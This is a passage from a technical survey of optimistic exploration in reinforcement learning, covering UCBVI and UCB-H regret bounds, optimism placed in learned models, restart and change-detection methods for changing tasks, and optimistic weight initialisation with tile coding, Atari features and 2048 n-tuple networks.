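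The constants are far too large for short runs. In the simpler version of UCBVI, the bonus is 7HL/√n, where L = ln(5SAT/δ) and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If the task above runs for 100,000 steps with δ = 0.05, the bonus exceeds H until the agent has tried an action in a given state about 20,600 times. At most four of the 80 state-action pairs can be tried that often, so almost every estimate would stay at H throughout. A usable version needs a much smaller constant, which the theorem does not cover.

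### UCB-H, line by line

UCBVI has to store a model and plan with it. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* that ordinary Q-learning can achieve a similar guarantee without a model. Their algorithm, UCB-H, keeps a separate table for each step h of an episode and works as follows.

1. Set every action value Q_h(s,a) to H and every count to zero.
2. In state s at step h, take the action with the highest Q_h(s,a). Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
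3. Add one to the count n for that action, and compute the bonus b_n = c√(H³ι/n). Here c is a constant and ι = ln(SAT/p), for a permitted failure probability p.
4. Move Q_h(s,a) towards the target r + V_{h+1}(s′) + b_n with step size α_n = (H+1)/(H+n).
5. Set V_h(s) to the highest action value in s, or to H if that is lower.

The agent adds nothing to the values when it chooses. All of its optimism is in the table, from two sources that act at different times. The proof makes this visible by writing the excess of an estimate over the optimal value, after n tries, as

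Q − Q⋆ = w₀(H − Q⋆) + Σ wᵢ(excess at the next state + sampling noise + bᵢ), summed over tries i = 1 to n.

Before the first try, w₀ is 1 and the sum is empty, so the starting value alone keeps the estimate high. The first step size is (H+1)/(H+1) = 1, so the first update erases the starting value and w₀ is zero afterwards. The bonuses then have to outweigh the sampling noise, and with high probability they always do. The excess at the next state is positive for the same reasons, by induction backwards from the end of the episode.

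In *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) studied OPIQ, a close relative of UCB-H. They proved that removing either its count bonus or its optimism about untried actions when the agent chooses can make regret grow in proportion to time, even on simple tasks.

The step size controls how much old targets count. Early targets contain estimates of later states that were still close to H, and a plain average would give them as much weight as recent targets. With H = 10, the last 100 of 1,000 tries carry about 68% of the weight in UCB-H, compared with 10% in a plain average. The proof also uses the fact that any single target's weights in all later estimates add up to exactly 1 + 1/H. An overestimate can therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H as it passes back through a whole episode, which is always less than 2.72. With plain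 averaging, the nth target's total weight is 1/n + 1/(n+1) + …, which has no upper limit.

At the theoretical settings, the bonus is so large relative to the starting value that a UCB-H agent is slow to try new actions. In the 20-state task, with c = 1 and p = 0.05, the first bonus is about 137, while an untried action stays at 10. UCB-H caps the state values at H but not the action values that the agent compares, so the agent chooses the action it has just tried over untried ones. At the last step of an episode, even an action with no reward keeps an estimate above 10 for at least its first 188 tries. The theorem still holds because all the estimates remain optimistic. UCBVI caps the action values themselves, so a tried action can at most tie with an untried one.

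Jin and colleagues compared the regret bounds in the same setting, where the transition probabilities may differ at each step of an episode. This setting adds a factor of √H to the bound for UCBVI. UCB-B is their variant of UCB-H with a variance-based bonus.

| Algorithm | Regret over T steps, ignoring logarithms | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | at least √(H⁴S²AT) | S²AH |
| UCBVI, variance-based | √(H²SAT) | S²AH |
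| Delayed Q-learning | T^(4/5), times factors of S, A and H | SAH |
| UCB-H | √(H⁴SAT) | SAH |
| UCB-B | √(H³SAT) | SAH |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | √(H²SAT) | |

UCB-H therefore comes within a factor of H of the best possible rate, and its memory grows linearly with the number of states rather than quadratically. These rates describe long runs. In the 20-state task, an agent can lose at most one unit of reward per step, and the UCB-H bound exceeds that maximum until about 19 million steps, even if its hidden constant is only 1.

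### Putting the optimism in the model

Optimistic starting values work poorly with a learned model. An agent that plans with a model updates its estimates many times between real steps, and each update removes some of the starting value. If the agent plans until the estimates stop changing, none of the starting value remains. In the unrewarded loop of the previous section, the value would fall from 100 to zero after a single try. Planning less would preserve the optimism but slow the spread of information about real rewards.

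In *The many faces of optimism*, Szita and Lőrincz (2008) avoided this conflict by putting the optimism in the model. They kept R-MAX's imaginary maximum-reward state, which they call the Garden of Eden, but dropped its waiting period. Their model starts with one imaginary transition to the Garden of Eden for every action, and the agent counts real transitions alongside it. After n tries of an action, the imaginary transition still has probability 1/(n+1) in the model. Planning cannot remove this transition, and the agent uses every observation immediately. The value of the unrewarded loop becomes 100/(1 + 0.01n), which is 50 after 100 tries.

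In effect, this adds a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, so the bonus eventually becomes too small to cover the error. The convergence proof therefore needs an imaginary reward so large that the error is negligible by the time this happens. For γ = 0.99 and a permitted loss of 1, the imaginary reward must be more than 100,000 times the largest real one.

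Szita and Lőrincz tested the method in 2008 on RiverSwim, a six-state task in which an agent swims along a river. The method collected a total reward of 3.20 million, compared with 3.09 million for MBIE-EB and 3.01 million for R-MAX. The differences are small, but they suggest that using each observation immediately does no harm.

An optimistic model and an optimistic value can be two descriptions of the same thing. In 2020, Neu and Pike-Burke, in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, considered algorithms that keep a set of plausible models and follow the best policy in the most favourable one. They proved that such an algorithm is equivalent to one that plans with the observed frequencies p̂ and adds the bonus

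max over plausible p of Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′)) V(s′),

where V is the optimistic value of the next state. Suppose an action has led equally often to a state worth 10 and to a state worth 0, and the data allow these probabilities to be wrong by up to 0.2. The most favourable model gives the better state a probability of 0.7, so the action is worth 7. The observed frequencies give 5, and the bonus is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which also makes 7. If both next states were worth 10, the bonus would be zero, because it would not matter where the action led.

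Choosing a model and a policy together is a non-convex problem because it involves multiplying unknown transition probabilities by unknown visit frequencies. Neu and Pike-Burke's proof treats each product as a single unknown, which makes the problem convex for many common measures of distance between two distributions. Standard duality theory then gives the bonus.

This makes such algorithms easier to analyse and to run. To prove optimism, one only has to show that the true model is probably in the plausible set. The algorithm can then be run by planning backwards with a bonus, and any larger bonus that is easier to compute also works if the values are capped. However, a set of plausible models covers more uncertainty than the agent needs to consider. The best bound that Neu and Pike-Burke list for algorithms of this type is √Γ times the optimal rate, where Γ is the largest number of states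 that one action can lead to.

### How often regret is very large

Most regret bounds hold on average or with one chosen probability, such as 95%, so they give little information about the rare runs that go badly. Fan and Glynn showed in 2024 that bandit algorithms designed to minimise expected regret can have a surprisingly high probability of extreme regret. In *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) derived the first bounds on the whole distribution of regret for standard optimistic tabular algorithms.

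One form of UCBVI, run for K episodes, uses a bonus proportional to √((0.5 S ln 2 + μK^α)/n), where μ is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Usual bonuses depend on K only through a logarithm, so this one shrinks more slowly and the agent explores for longer.

The bound starts from a baseline regret proportional to 0.5 S ln 2 + μK^α and inversely proportional to the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. Above this baseline, the bound on the probability of a larger regret at first falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution, then levels off at roughly exp(−K^α). This remaining probability is the chance that the estimates fail to be optimistic in some episode, after which the proof cannot limit the regret. If the bonus depends on the current episode number rather than on K, the bound keeps falling beyond that point, but more slowly.

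Choosing α involves a tradeoff between average performance and the risk of rare but severe failures. In the 20-state task, with 10,000 episodes and μ = 1, the bound on the probability that optimism ever fails is about 1.6% at α = 0.25. Raising α to 0.5 lowers the bound to about 1 in 10^80 but makes the baseline about six times as high.

Khodadadian and Moharrami proved similar bounds for a form of optimistic Q-learning based on UCB-H. For both algorithms, the baseline is informative only in very long runs. With a gap of 1 and α = 0.25, the baseline for UCBVI in this task is over 100 million, but an agent can lose at most 100,000 in 10,000 episodes.

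## Tasks that change after the agent has explored

An agent with optimistic starting values explores early and then stops, which works only if the task stays the same. In the two-armed bandit from the first section, arm A gave 0.5 and arm B gave 0.8, and the agent tried A five times before settling on B. By then its estimate for A had fallen to 0.795. If A starts giving 1 on step 1,000, the agent's estimate for A stays at 0.795 and its estimate for B stays at about 0.8, so it plays B forever.

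If B's reward dropped to 0.6, the next reward would pull the agent's estimate of B down to about 0.78, and the agent would try A again. A greedy agent can therefore detect that the action it is taking has become worse, but not that one it has abandoned has improved.

Sutton and Barto regard optimistic starting values as a simple trick for tasks that do not change. "The beginning of time occurs only once", they write, so a method that treats it specially is unlikely to help when the agent needs to explore again. They make the same criticism of plain averages, which give every later reward equal weight.

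Their shortcut maze shows the problem in a task with many states. An agent learns to walk around the left end of a barrier, and after 3,000 steps a shorter path opens on the right. Dyna-Q, which learns a model of the maze and plans with it, never found the shortcut. Its model did not include the new path, so more planning made the agent less likely to look there. Occasional random moves did not help either, because reaching the gap took many of them in a row.

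### Moving targets in a fixed world

An action's value can also change when the environment stays the same. Suppose a door leads to a room where good play earns 10, but the agent at first plays badly and earns 2. If the agent learns the value of its current policy, the door is worth 2 now and 10 once the agent has learned to play well. An agent that stops choosing the door too early never discovers the higher value. Optimistic initial values in a table protect against this mistake while the room still contains untried actions, but not after learning has removed the optimism.

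Features can have a similar effect if they make different states look the same. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in state X and 0 in state Y, and the agent cannot tell the two states apart. While the agent spends 90% of its time in Y, the action appears to be worth 0.1. If a change of policy later takes the agent to X 90% of the time, the action is worth 0.9 on average. But if the agent has already settled on an alternative worth 0.5, it has no reason to try the action again.

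Methods for fixed tasks therefore often need to discount old data too. UCLS, a least-squares method covered later, uses exponential averages that give more weight to recent data. Long training can also reduce a neural network's ability to learn, which is known as loss of plasticity.

### Confidence bounds return slowly

UCB1's radius, √(2 ln t/n), grows while an arm goes unplayed, so the agent never permanently stops trying any arm. But the logarithm grows very slowly. Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.3 and arm B has an average of 0.8. If we ignore B's radius, which is small after many plays, the agent tries A again when A's radius reaches 0.5. That happens when ln t = n/8, so each try of A comes at a time step e^(1/8), or about 1.13, times the previous one. After 100,000 steps the agent has tried A about 92 times, and it may take another 13,000 steps before it tries A again.

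If A has risen to 1 in the meantime, one try raises its average by 0.0075 and shrinks its radius by only 0.0027, so A stays ahead and the agent keeps playing it.

Old data are a bigger problem when the agent's preferred action gets worse. If B's reward drops to zero after 100,000 steps, its average still includes almost 100,000 rewards from before the drop. The average takes about 166,000 zeros to fall to 0.3. The agent tries A more often as B's average falls, but it plays B more than 75,000 further times before its total plays of A reach 1,000. An estimate with a constant step size of 0.1 would fall below 0.3 after ten zeros.

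UCB1 slowly returns to actions it has stopped choosing, but MBIE-EB and UCB-H, the tabular methods of the previous section, may not. The logarithm in their bonus is a constant fixed in advance, so an action's bonus shrinks when the agent tries that action and otherwise stays the same. If the preferred action keeps its value, the agent does not go back to an action it has abandoned.

### Bonuses that grow with waiting time

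Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to Dyna-Q for actions the agent has not tried recently. If the model predicts a reward r for an action last tried τ steps ago, the planner uses

r + κ√τ,

where κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.01, the bonus makes up a gap of 0.5 after 2,500 steps, however often the agent tried the action in the past.

Because the bonus is part of planning, it also raises the values of earlier actions. The agent can therefore plan a long route to test an action at the end. In the shortcut maze, Dyna-Q+ found the new path.

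Incremental Q-learning, the second algorithm of Even-Dar and Mansour, makes the agent greedy on Q(s,a) + A(s,a), where A is a promotion term. On every visit to state s, it changes as follows:

- If the agent takes action a, A(s,a) returns to zero.
- If it takes another action, A(s,a) grows by ψ(n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried a in s.

The function ψ starts at 1 and decreases towards zero, as 1/n does. After n tries, an action whose value is h below the best is tried again about h/ψ(n) visits later. With ψ(n) = 1/n and h = 0.5, the interval after 92 tries is about 46 visits, and it keeps growing.

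Even-Dar and Mansour proved that in a fixed task, an agent using incremental Q-learning tries every action infinitely often, its estimates converge to the optimal values, and the share of inferior actions it takes goes to zero. They describe the method as ε-greedy exploration without the randomness, and the two performed similarly in their 2001 experiment with 50 states. Like ε-greedy exploration, incremental Q-learning gives the agent no reason to cross several states to reach a neglected action, because its promotion term does not enter the learning targets.

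### Forgetting old data

Another approach is to compute UCB1's average and radius from recent data only. Sliding-window UCB uses the last W steps. If the agent played an arm n_W times in that window, its upper bound is

(average reward in the window) + √(2 ln min(t,W) / n_W).

Discounted UCB instead gives a reward from k steps ago a weight of λ^k, with λ slightly below 1. Each arm's count n_λ is the sum of its rewards' weights, its average uses the same weights, and its radius is √(2 ln D/n_λ), where D is the sum of n_λ over all arms. With λ = 0.999, D approaches 1,000, so the agent's effective memory is about 1,000 steps. In both versions, an unused arm's count falls, so its radius grows much faster than the logarithm in UCB1.

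The best memory length depends on how much the task changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measured change by adding up, over all steps, the largest move in any arm's mean reward. An arm that rises by 0.7 adds 0.7 to this total V, whether it rises at once or over 1,000 steps. They compared the agent with one that knows the best arm at every moment, a standard called dynamic regret. For K arms and T steps, they proved that the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

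(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Even a constant amount of change therefore makes regret grow faster than in a fixed bandit, where it is of order √T. With V = 1 and a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. If V grows in proportion to T, no method can achieve sublinear regret. Besbes and colleagues credit Garivier and Moulines (2011) with achieving regret of order √T in the easier case where the best arm changes only a finite number of times.

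### Starting again

The simplest way to forget old data is to restart the learner every m steps, which also renews its initial optimism. Learning from scratch adds regret of about √m in each block, or T/√m over all T steps. If the task changes within a block, data from earlier in the block becomes inaccurate. This can add regret on up to m steps, each by as much as the task has changed in that block, for a total of at most about mV, where V is the total change over all blocks. The two sources of regret are equal when m = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3)T^(2/3). For a million steps and V = 1, the agent should restart every 10,000 steps.

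*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) makes this calculation for bandits whose rewards are weighted sums of features. When nothing changes, its rule sets the block length to T, so the agent never restarts and regret grows only as √T, but choosing this length requires knowing in advance that nothing will change.

RestartQ-UCB, by Mao and colleagues, applies scheduled restarts to Q-learning with confidence bonuses. It divides training into epochs and begins each one by clearing its counts and resetting every action value at step h to H−h+1, the highest possible remaining reward in an episode of H steps. If Δ is the total change in rewards and transition probabilities over T steps, the number of epochs is

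Δ^(2/3) T^(1/3) / (SAH²)^(1/3).

For the previous section's task with 20 states, four actions and ten-step episodes, a million steps with Δ = 1 gives five epochs. The regret is of order (SAΔ)^(1/3) H T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) gives a lower bound with the same dependence on S, A, Δ and T, but for tasks without episodes.

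In practice, this schedule wastes a lot of experience. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that RestartQ-UCB forgets everything at each restart and restarts even when its policy still works. They tested three changes:

- **Partial restarts** raise each learned value only by the most that the true value could have changed. If only rewards change, and by at most 0.1 in total, a learned value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 instead of to the maximum. This requires a known limit on the change.
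- **Adaptive restarts** compare the reward the agent would earn by carrying on at its current rate with the reward it would earn by relearning and then returning to its best past rate.
- **Selective restarts** adjust only the values on paths that led to a surprising result.

Partial and adaptive restarts together reduced dynamic regret compared with RestartQ-UCB, by 74% on small random tasks and by 45% on a combination lock that changed about every 1,000 episodes. Selective restarts, applied to RandomizedQ, reduced it by 91% on the lock. Each result is from five runs, and none of these modifications has a regret guarantee. Adaptive restarts happen only when the agent's reward falls, so a new shortcut does not trigger one.

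In the same experiments, Nonaka and colleagues tuned the confidence parameter of RestartQ-UCB and found that the best setting made the confidence bonus exactly zero. Without the bonus, the regret proof no longer holds, and the renewed starting values are the agent's only source of optimism.

### Renewing optimism without erasing the estimates

Continual Optimistic Initialization, or COIN, renews optimism without discarding what the agent has learned. Dey, Ault and Sharon (2024), in *Continual Optimistic Initialization for Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let a greedy Q-learning agent run until its values have nearly settled along the paths it takes. They then add the same amount b to every action value:

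b = max over visited states of (highest Q − lowest Q) + ε_b,

where ε_b is a small positive number. Adding a constant does not change which action ranks first, so the agent initially acts as before. But further experience lowers the values of the actions it takes, while the neglected ones keep their increase.

In the bandit that opened this section, the estimates were 0.795 for A and 0.8 for B. With ε_b = 0.1, b is about 0.105, and adding it raises the estimates to 0.900 and 0.905. One reward of 0.8 lowers B's estimate to about 0.894, so the agent tries A. If A now gives 1, its estimate rises and the agent stays with it. If A still gives 0.5, the agent returns to B for good after trying A three times, at a loss of 0.9 in reward.

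Dey and colleagues proved that an agent that stores its value estimates in a table tries every action infinitely often, without keeping counts. Each renewal raises a neglected action's estimate by at least ε_b, while learning keeps moving the preferred action's estimate back towards its true value, so the neglected action must eventually have the highest estimate. The proof does not cover how quickly the agent adapts to a change.

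The main test of COIN was a gridworld bridge. The agent starts near the middle, with a goal worth 10 at the left end, one worth 30 at the right end and a penalty of 10 for falling off. At episode 5,000, a new path opens to a goal worth 40. On a bridge seven columns long, only COIN found the new goal. Ordinary optimistic initialisation, UCB and random exploration all failed, both with reliable moves and with a 1% chance of slipping. But COIN's returns dropped sharply at each renewal. The renewals in this test followed a fixed schedule of one every 2,000 or 4,000 episodes, so it did not show whether the agent can choose good times for them by itself.

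Raising every value directly is impractical in a neural network, so dual-COIN instead subtracts a constant c from every reward. In an endless task, this lowers the true values by c/(1−γ), so the existing estimates become optimistic. If episodes can end at different times, the subtraction also acts as a penalty on each step, which encourages the agent to finish early. Dual-COIN learned faster than the alternatives on four of six benchmarks and matched the best of them on the other two. Those six tasks do not change, so the results are evidence about exploration in general rather than about adaptation.

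### Restarting when something changes

Scheduled restarts and fixed memory lengths need to match the rate of change, which the agent usually does not know. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed MASTER to remove this requirement. They stated that its regret is of order

min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3)},

where L is the number of changes and Δ their total size, without the agent knowing either.

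MASTER runs copies of a learner over periods of different lengths and uses their optimistic estimates to detect change. In a fixed task, the agent should not earn much more than an optimistic estimate of the best possible reward, so if it does, something has probably improved. If its rewards stay far below the estimate for too long, something has probably got worse. MASTER restarts in either case.

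The difficulty is how large a difference counts as "far". In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculated the thresholds with all constants included. In a run of a million steps, the test for improvement needs a difference of at least 15.6 and the test for decline needs at least 5.2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1. They proved that both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, and that the regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 4 × 10^14 steps.

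MASTER's stated regret guarantee is currently unproved. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) found an error in the proof and could not repair it. The proof conditions on an event that alters MASTER's random schedule, but its later calculations assume the schedule is unaltered.

Their own method, DARLING, looks for changes directly. At regular intervals it interrupts the learner for an episode of random actions and uses the data only to test whether any average reward or transition probability has shifted. If it detects a shift, the learner restarts. For N abrupt changes over T episodes, its regret is of order √(SAH³NT), ignoring logarithms, which matches a lower bound they proved in the same paper. DARLING also outperformed existing methods in their experiments, including on tasks that changed gradually.

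The theorem assumes that the changes are far enough apart and that the agent can reach the places where they happen. The second assumption matters because an episode of random actions will rarely reach a change that takes a long run of correct moves to get to.

*Detection Augmented Learning in Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a bandit learner with a change detector and forced tries of selected arms. The forced tries are needed because a good learner soon concentrates on the best arm and would otherwise miss changes in the others. They need not cover every arm. If rewards are a weighted sum of d features, trying d suitably chosen arms is enough, because any change in the weights alters the reward of at least one of them. In all nine kinds of bandit tested, the method beat existing methods, including ones given the amount of change in advance.

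### The cost when nothing changes

An agent that keeps checking for changes loses reward if none occur. The table applies several of these rules to a two-armed bandit with a constant gap of 0.5 between the arms, ignoring noise and the better arm's radius.

| Rule | Tries of the worse arm in a million steps | Reward lost | Wait until the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 110 | 55 | 133,000 steps |
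| Dyna-Q+ bonus, κ = 0.01 | 400 | 200 | 2,500 steps |
| Incremental Q-learning, ψ(n) = 1/n | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 steps |
| Incremental Q-learning, ψ(n) = e^(1−n) | 16 | 8 | 1.6 million steps |
| Sliding-window UCB, W = 10,000 | 7,400 | 3,700 | 136 steps on average |

The Dyna-Q+ bonus and the sliding window keep exploring at the same rate forever, so their regret in a fixed task grows in proportion to time. UCB1 and incremental Q-learning explore less over time, which keeps long-run regret low but makes them slower to detect a late change. McGill University's lecture slides state that an agent can never stop exploring, but leave open whether it should explore less over time.

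How often the agent should check the worse arm depends on how likely that arm is to improve. Suppose it has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of becoming 0.2 better than the favourite. Checking it every τ steps reduces the average reward by 0.5/τ per step. An improvement goes unnoticed for τ/2 steps on average, which loses another 0.000001τ per step. The total loss is lowest at τ ≈ 700. If improvements are 100 times rarer, the best interval is about 7,000 steps, and if they never happen, the agent should not check at all.

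## Optimistic starting weights with fixed features

An agent that estimates values as a weighted sum of features can still start optimistically, but learning about one action can lower its estimate for another it has never tried. The features determine how high the estimates start and how long they stay high.

### Tiles and bumps

Tile coding is a common way to turn a continuous state, such as a position and a speed, into features. It lays several grids over the state space, each slightly offset from the others. Each cell is a tile with its own weight and a feature that is 1 if the state lies inside the tile and 0 otherwise. With eight grids, every state activates eight tiles, and its estimated value is the sum of their weights. Each action usually has its own set of weights.

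Radial basis functions are smooth bumps instead of tiles. Each has the value exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance from the state to the function's centre and σ sets the width. The value is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 as d grows.

Both kinds of feature suit optimistic initialisation because they are never negative and they are local. Equal positive weights therefore give a positive estimate everywhere, and an update in one place has little or no effect on distant states. A straight line has neither property. Suppose the estimate is w₀ + w₁x for x between −1 and 1, starting with w₀ = 100 and w₁ = 0. If the agent learns that the states at both ends are worth 0, both weights must be 0. The estimate is then 0 at every point in between, although the agent has never visited those states.

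For local, non-negative features, Kumaraswamy and colleagues advise setting every weight to G_max. With eight active tiles, this makes the estimate eight times G_max, whereas weights of G_max/8 give exactly G_max. In the unrewarded loop from the section on tables, with γ = 0.99, an agent that corrects a tenth of the error at each update needs about 2,080 updates to lower the estimate from 800 to the intended 100.

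With radial basis functions, the right weight depends on the sum of the features. If the centres are 0.1 apart on a line and σ is also 0.1, the features sum to about 2.5 in the middle of the range and 1.75 at its ends, so weights of G_max are optimistic everywhere. If σ is 0.03, the features sum to only 0.5 halfway between two centres, and the same weights give a value of half G_max there. If each feature is divided by the sum of all the features, weights of G_max give exactly G_max in every state.

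### How optimism leaks away

Suppose G_max is 100, so that each of the eight active weights starts at 12.5. The agent visits one state repeatedly and learns that an action there is worth 0, which lowers all eight weights to 0. A nearby state that the agent has never visited shares six of the eight active tiles, so its estimate for the same action falls from 100 to 2 × 12.5 = 25.

If the action is really worth 60 in the second state and the agent has an alternative worth 40, it will choose the alternative and never discover its mistake.

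Updates in several states can together remove the optimism from a state the agent has never visited. On a line with tiles 0.2 wide, the state at 0.5 shares four of its eight tiles with the state at 0.4 and the other four with the state at 0.6. Once the agent has learned that an action is worth 0 in both of those states, its estimate for that action at 0.5 is also 0.

The same sharing speeds up learning when neighbouring states have similar values, because the agent does not need to test each one. Tile width sets the balance between the two effects. The table is for a two-dimensional state, with each dimension running from 0 to 1, and eight grids, each offset by an eighth of a tile. It does not account for the edges.

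| Tile width | Tiles shared by two states 0.05 apart | Estimate left in the unvisited state | Visited places that can remove all optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 of 8 | 12.5 | about 6 |
| 0.2 | 6 of 8 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 8 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | none | 100 | 400 |

The last column gives the number of points in a square grid spaced one tile width apart, which together touch every tile. An agent with wide tiles can finish exploring after visiting a few places, but it may miss a narrow doorway. With narrow tiles, it will probably find the doorway, but only after testing hundreds of places that turn out to be alike.

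### States with different numbers of features

Weights of G_max/8 work because every state has eight active tiles. In many other feature sets, the number of active features varies between states. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) divides the Atari screen into 14 × 16 blocks and uses features that record which of 128 colours appear in each block. This gives 28,672 features, and the number that are active changes with the picture.

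Suppose a plain screen activates 250 features and a busy one 500. Weights of 0.4 give the plain screen an estimate of 100 and the busy one 200, so a greedy agent heads for busy screens whether or not it has already explored them. Weights of 0.2 lower the busy screen's estimate to 100 but the plain one's to 50, which may be too low to be optimistic, so no single weight suits both. Machado and colleagues state the requirement as a constant norm, or length, of the feature vector, which depends only on the number of active features when each feature is either 0 or 1.

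One remedy is to add the opposite of every feature, which is active exactly when the original is not. Every state then has 28,672 active features out of 57,344. Machado and colleagues object that this doubles the number of features and slows updates, because an algorithm can no longer skip the many features that are zero.

Adding the opposites also makes leakage much worse. Suppose two screens have 300 active features each, 200 of them in common. With the original features, learning that one screen is worth 0 leaves the other with a third of its starting value. With the opposites added, the screens share 28,472 of their 28,672 active features, so the other screen keeps only 0.7% of its starting value.

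### Moving the optimism into the rewards

Machado and colleagues instead left all the weights at zero and subtracted a constant from every reward, which has the same effect as raising every starting value.

Suppose the agent subtracts c from each reward and learns an estimate Q̃. Let v = c/(1−γ), and define Q = Q̃ + v. The temporal-difference error is then

(r − c) + γQ̃(s′,a′) − Q̃(s,a) = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) − c + (1−γ)v.

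The last two terms cancel, which leaves the ordinary error for Q with the original rewards. The errors and weight updates are therefore the same as for an agent that receives the original rewards and starts with an estimate of v everywhere. Adding v to the value of every action does not change which one ranks first, so the two agents also behave identically. Since v is not multiplied by any feature, it is the same for a screen with 250 active features as for one with 500. The shift makes the starting values uniform, but updates in one state can still reduce the optimism about unvisited states that share its features.

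Dual-COIN, described in the previous section, uses this equivalence to renew optimism during training. Sun and colleagues have applied the same equivalence to deep networks. Full optimism, with v = G_max, requires c = R_max, so no shifted reward is positive.

The designer may not know R_max, however. Machado and colleagues therefore measure rewards in units of the first non-zero reward the agent receives, r_first, and use

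r̃ = r/|r_first| + (γ − 1).

Here c = 1 − γ, so v = 1. The agent starts by expecting one reward the size of the first non-zero reward, to be collected on the next step. It does not need to know that size in advance, because until that reward arrives, r is zero and r̃ is γ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is a penalty of 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of −1 over an endless task.

Machado and colleagues call this a mild form of optimism and say it is often sufficient when rewards are rare. The starting value of 1 is far below G_max, which is 100 in these units if the first reward is also the largest. An agent that has learned to collect a reward of 1 every 50 steps has a return between about 1.5 and 2.5, so it no longer prefers an untried action with a starting value of 1. If the first reward is much smaller than later ones, the starting value is hardly optimistic.

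### A charge for ending early

In an episodic task, this shift, like dual-COIN's, gives the agent an incentive to finish early, even by losing the game. A finished episode has a shifted value of 0, which corresponds to v = 1 on the original scale, so finishing looks as good as earning another reward.

Machado and colleagues cancel the incentive with a final reward of

r_end = γ^(T−k+1) − 1,

where T is the maximum length of an episode and k is the number of steps it lasted. This is what the agent would have paid over another T−k+1 steps, because

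(γ−1)(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) = γ^n − 1.

With γ = 0.99, this penalty is 0.63 if 100 such steps remain and 0.99 if 500 remain. The total penalty now depends only on the time limit, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early.

### Two Atari games

Machado and colleagues tested the method in 2014 with Sarsa(λ), a form of Sarsa that applies each error to several earlier steps as well as the latest one. They compared it with Sarsa(λ) without optimism at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.5, averaging 30 runs per setting.

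In Freeway, a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. The agent has 18 actions and must choose "up" often enough over dozens of steps to get across, so random play rarely scores. The optimistic agent learned faster at both step sizes and did best at 0.01.

In Private Eye, the player has to travel right through several screens and avoid enemies, with rewards of 100 along the way and a much larger one at the end. The optimistic agent took much longer to learn that some states were bad, because it kept revisiting them, expecting a higher return. But at the larger step size, it found rewards of a size that ordinary Sarsa(λ) never reached. Two games are too few to tell how often the benefit outweighs the delay.

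### The game 2048

A larger test uses 2048, a puzzle on a 4 × 4 board. The player slides all the tiles in one direction. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile of twice the value, and the player scores that value. The game then puts a new 2 or 4 in a random empty cell.

Many programs for 2048 estimate the value of a position with an n-tuple network. The network has m fixed groups of n cells, and each group has a table with one weight for every combination of tiles those cells can hold. The estimate is the sum of m weights, one from each table. As with tile coding, the number of active features is the same for every position.

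Earlier 2048 programs played greedily and started these weights at zero, which is pessimistic because all rewards in the game are positive. Their designers had tried random moves, found that these made the results worse, and assumed that the random new tiles provided enough exploration. In *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048*, Guei, Chen and Wu (2021) instead set every weight to V/m, where V is the desired starting estimate. Even-Dar and Mansour's proof requires V to be at least the highest possible score, but programs score so far below that maximum that training would take too long. Guei, Chen and Wu therefore tried lower values, training five networks per setting for 100 million games each.

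| Starting estimate V | Average score, 8 groups of 6 cells | Games reaching a 32,768 tile, 8 groups | Average score, 4 groups of 6 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 309,208 | 0% | 251,920 |
| 40,000 | 306,438 | 0% | 254,784 |
| 80,000 | 365,364 | 21.2% | 253,393 |
| 160,000 | 369,172 | 22.5% | 244,875 |
| 320,000 | 361,471 | 21.8% | 239,075 |
| 640,000 | 339,492 | 18.1% | 228,032 |

In the larger network, a starting estimate of 160,000 raised the average score by 19%. That estimate is only about half of what the network scored in a whole game when trained from zero, so it is not optimistic for an opening position. It probably helps because the agent needs to explore late in the game, when much less of the score is still to come. Guei and colleagues suspect that with a starting estimate of 640,000, the weights had not finished falling by the end of training.

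Nobody knows the optimal values for the full 2048 board, so it is hard to tell in which states a given set of starting weights is optimistic. Kaneko and Yamashita (2025), in *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3*, computed the exact optimal values for a board with one row fewer, which has 1.15 trillion states. Perfect play on this board scores about 50,724 on average from the most common starting positions. Researchers could use such a board to check directly whether an agent's estimates are optimistic.

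In the smaller network, optimism did not help ordinary temporal-difference learning but did help temporal coherence learning, which reduces a weight's step size when its errors keep changing sign. With temporal coherence learning, starting at 320,000 instead of zero raised the average score from 265,481 to 280,281 and the share of games reaching a 32,768 tile from zero to 5.3%.

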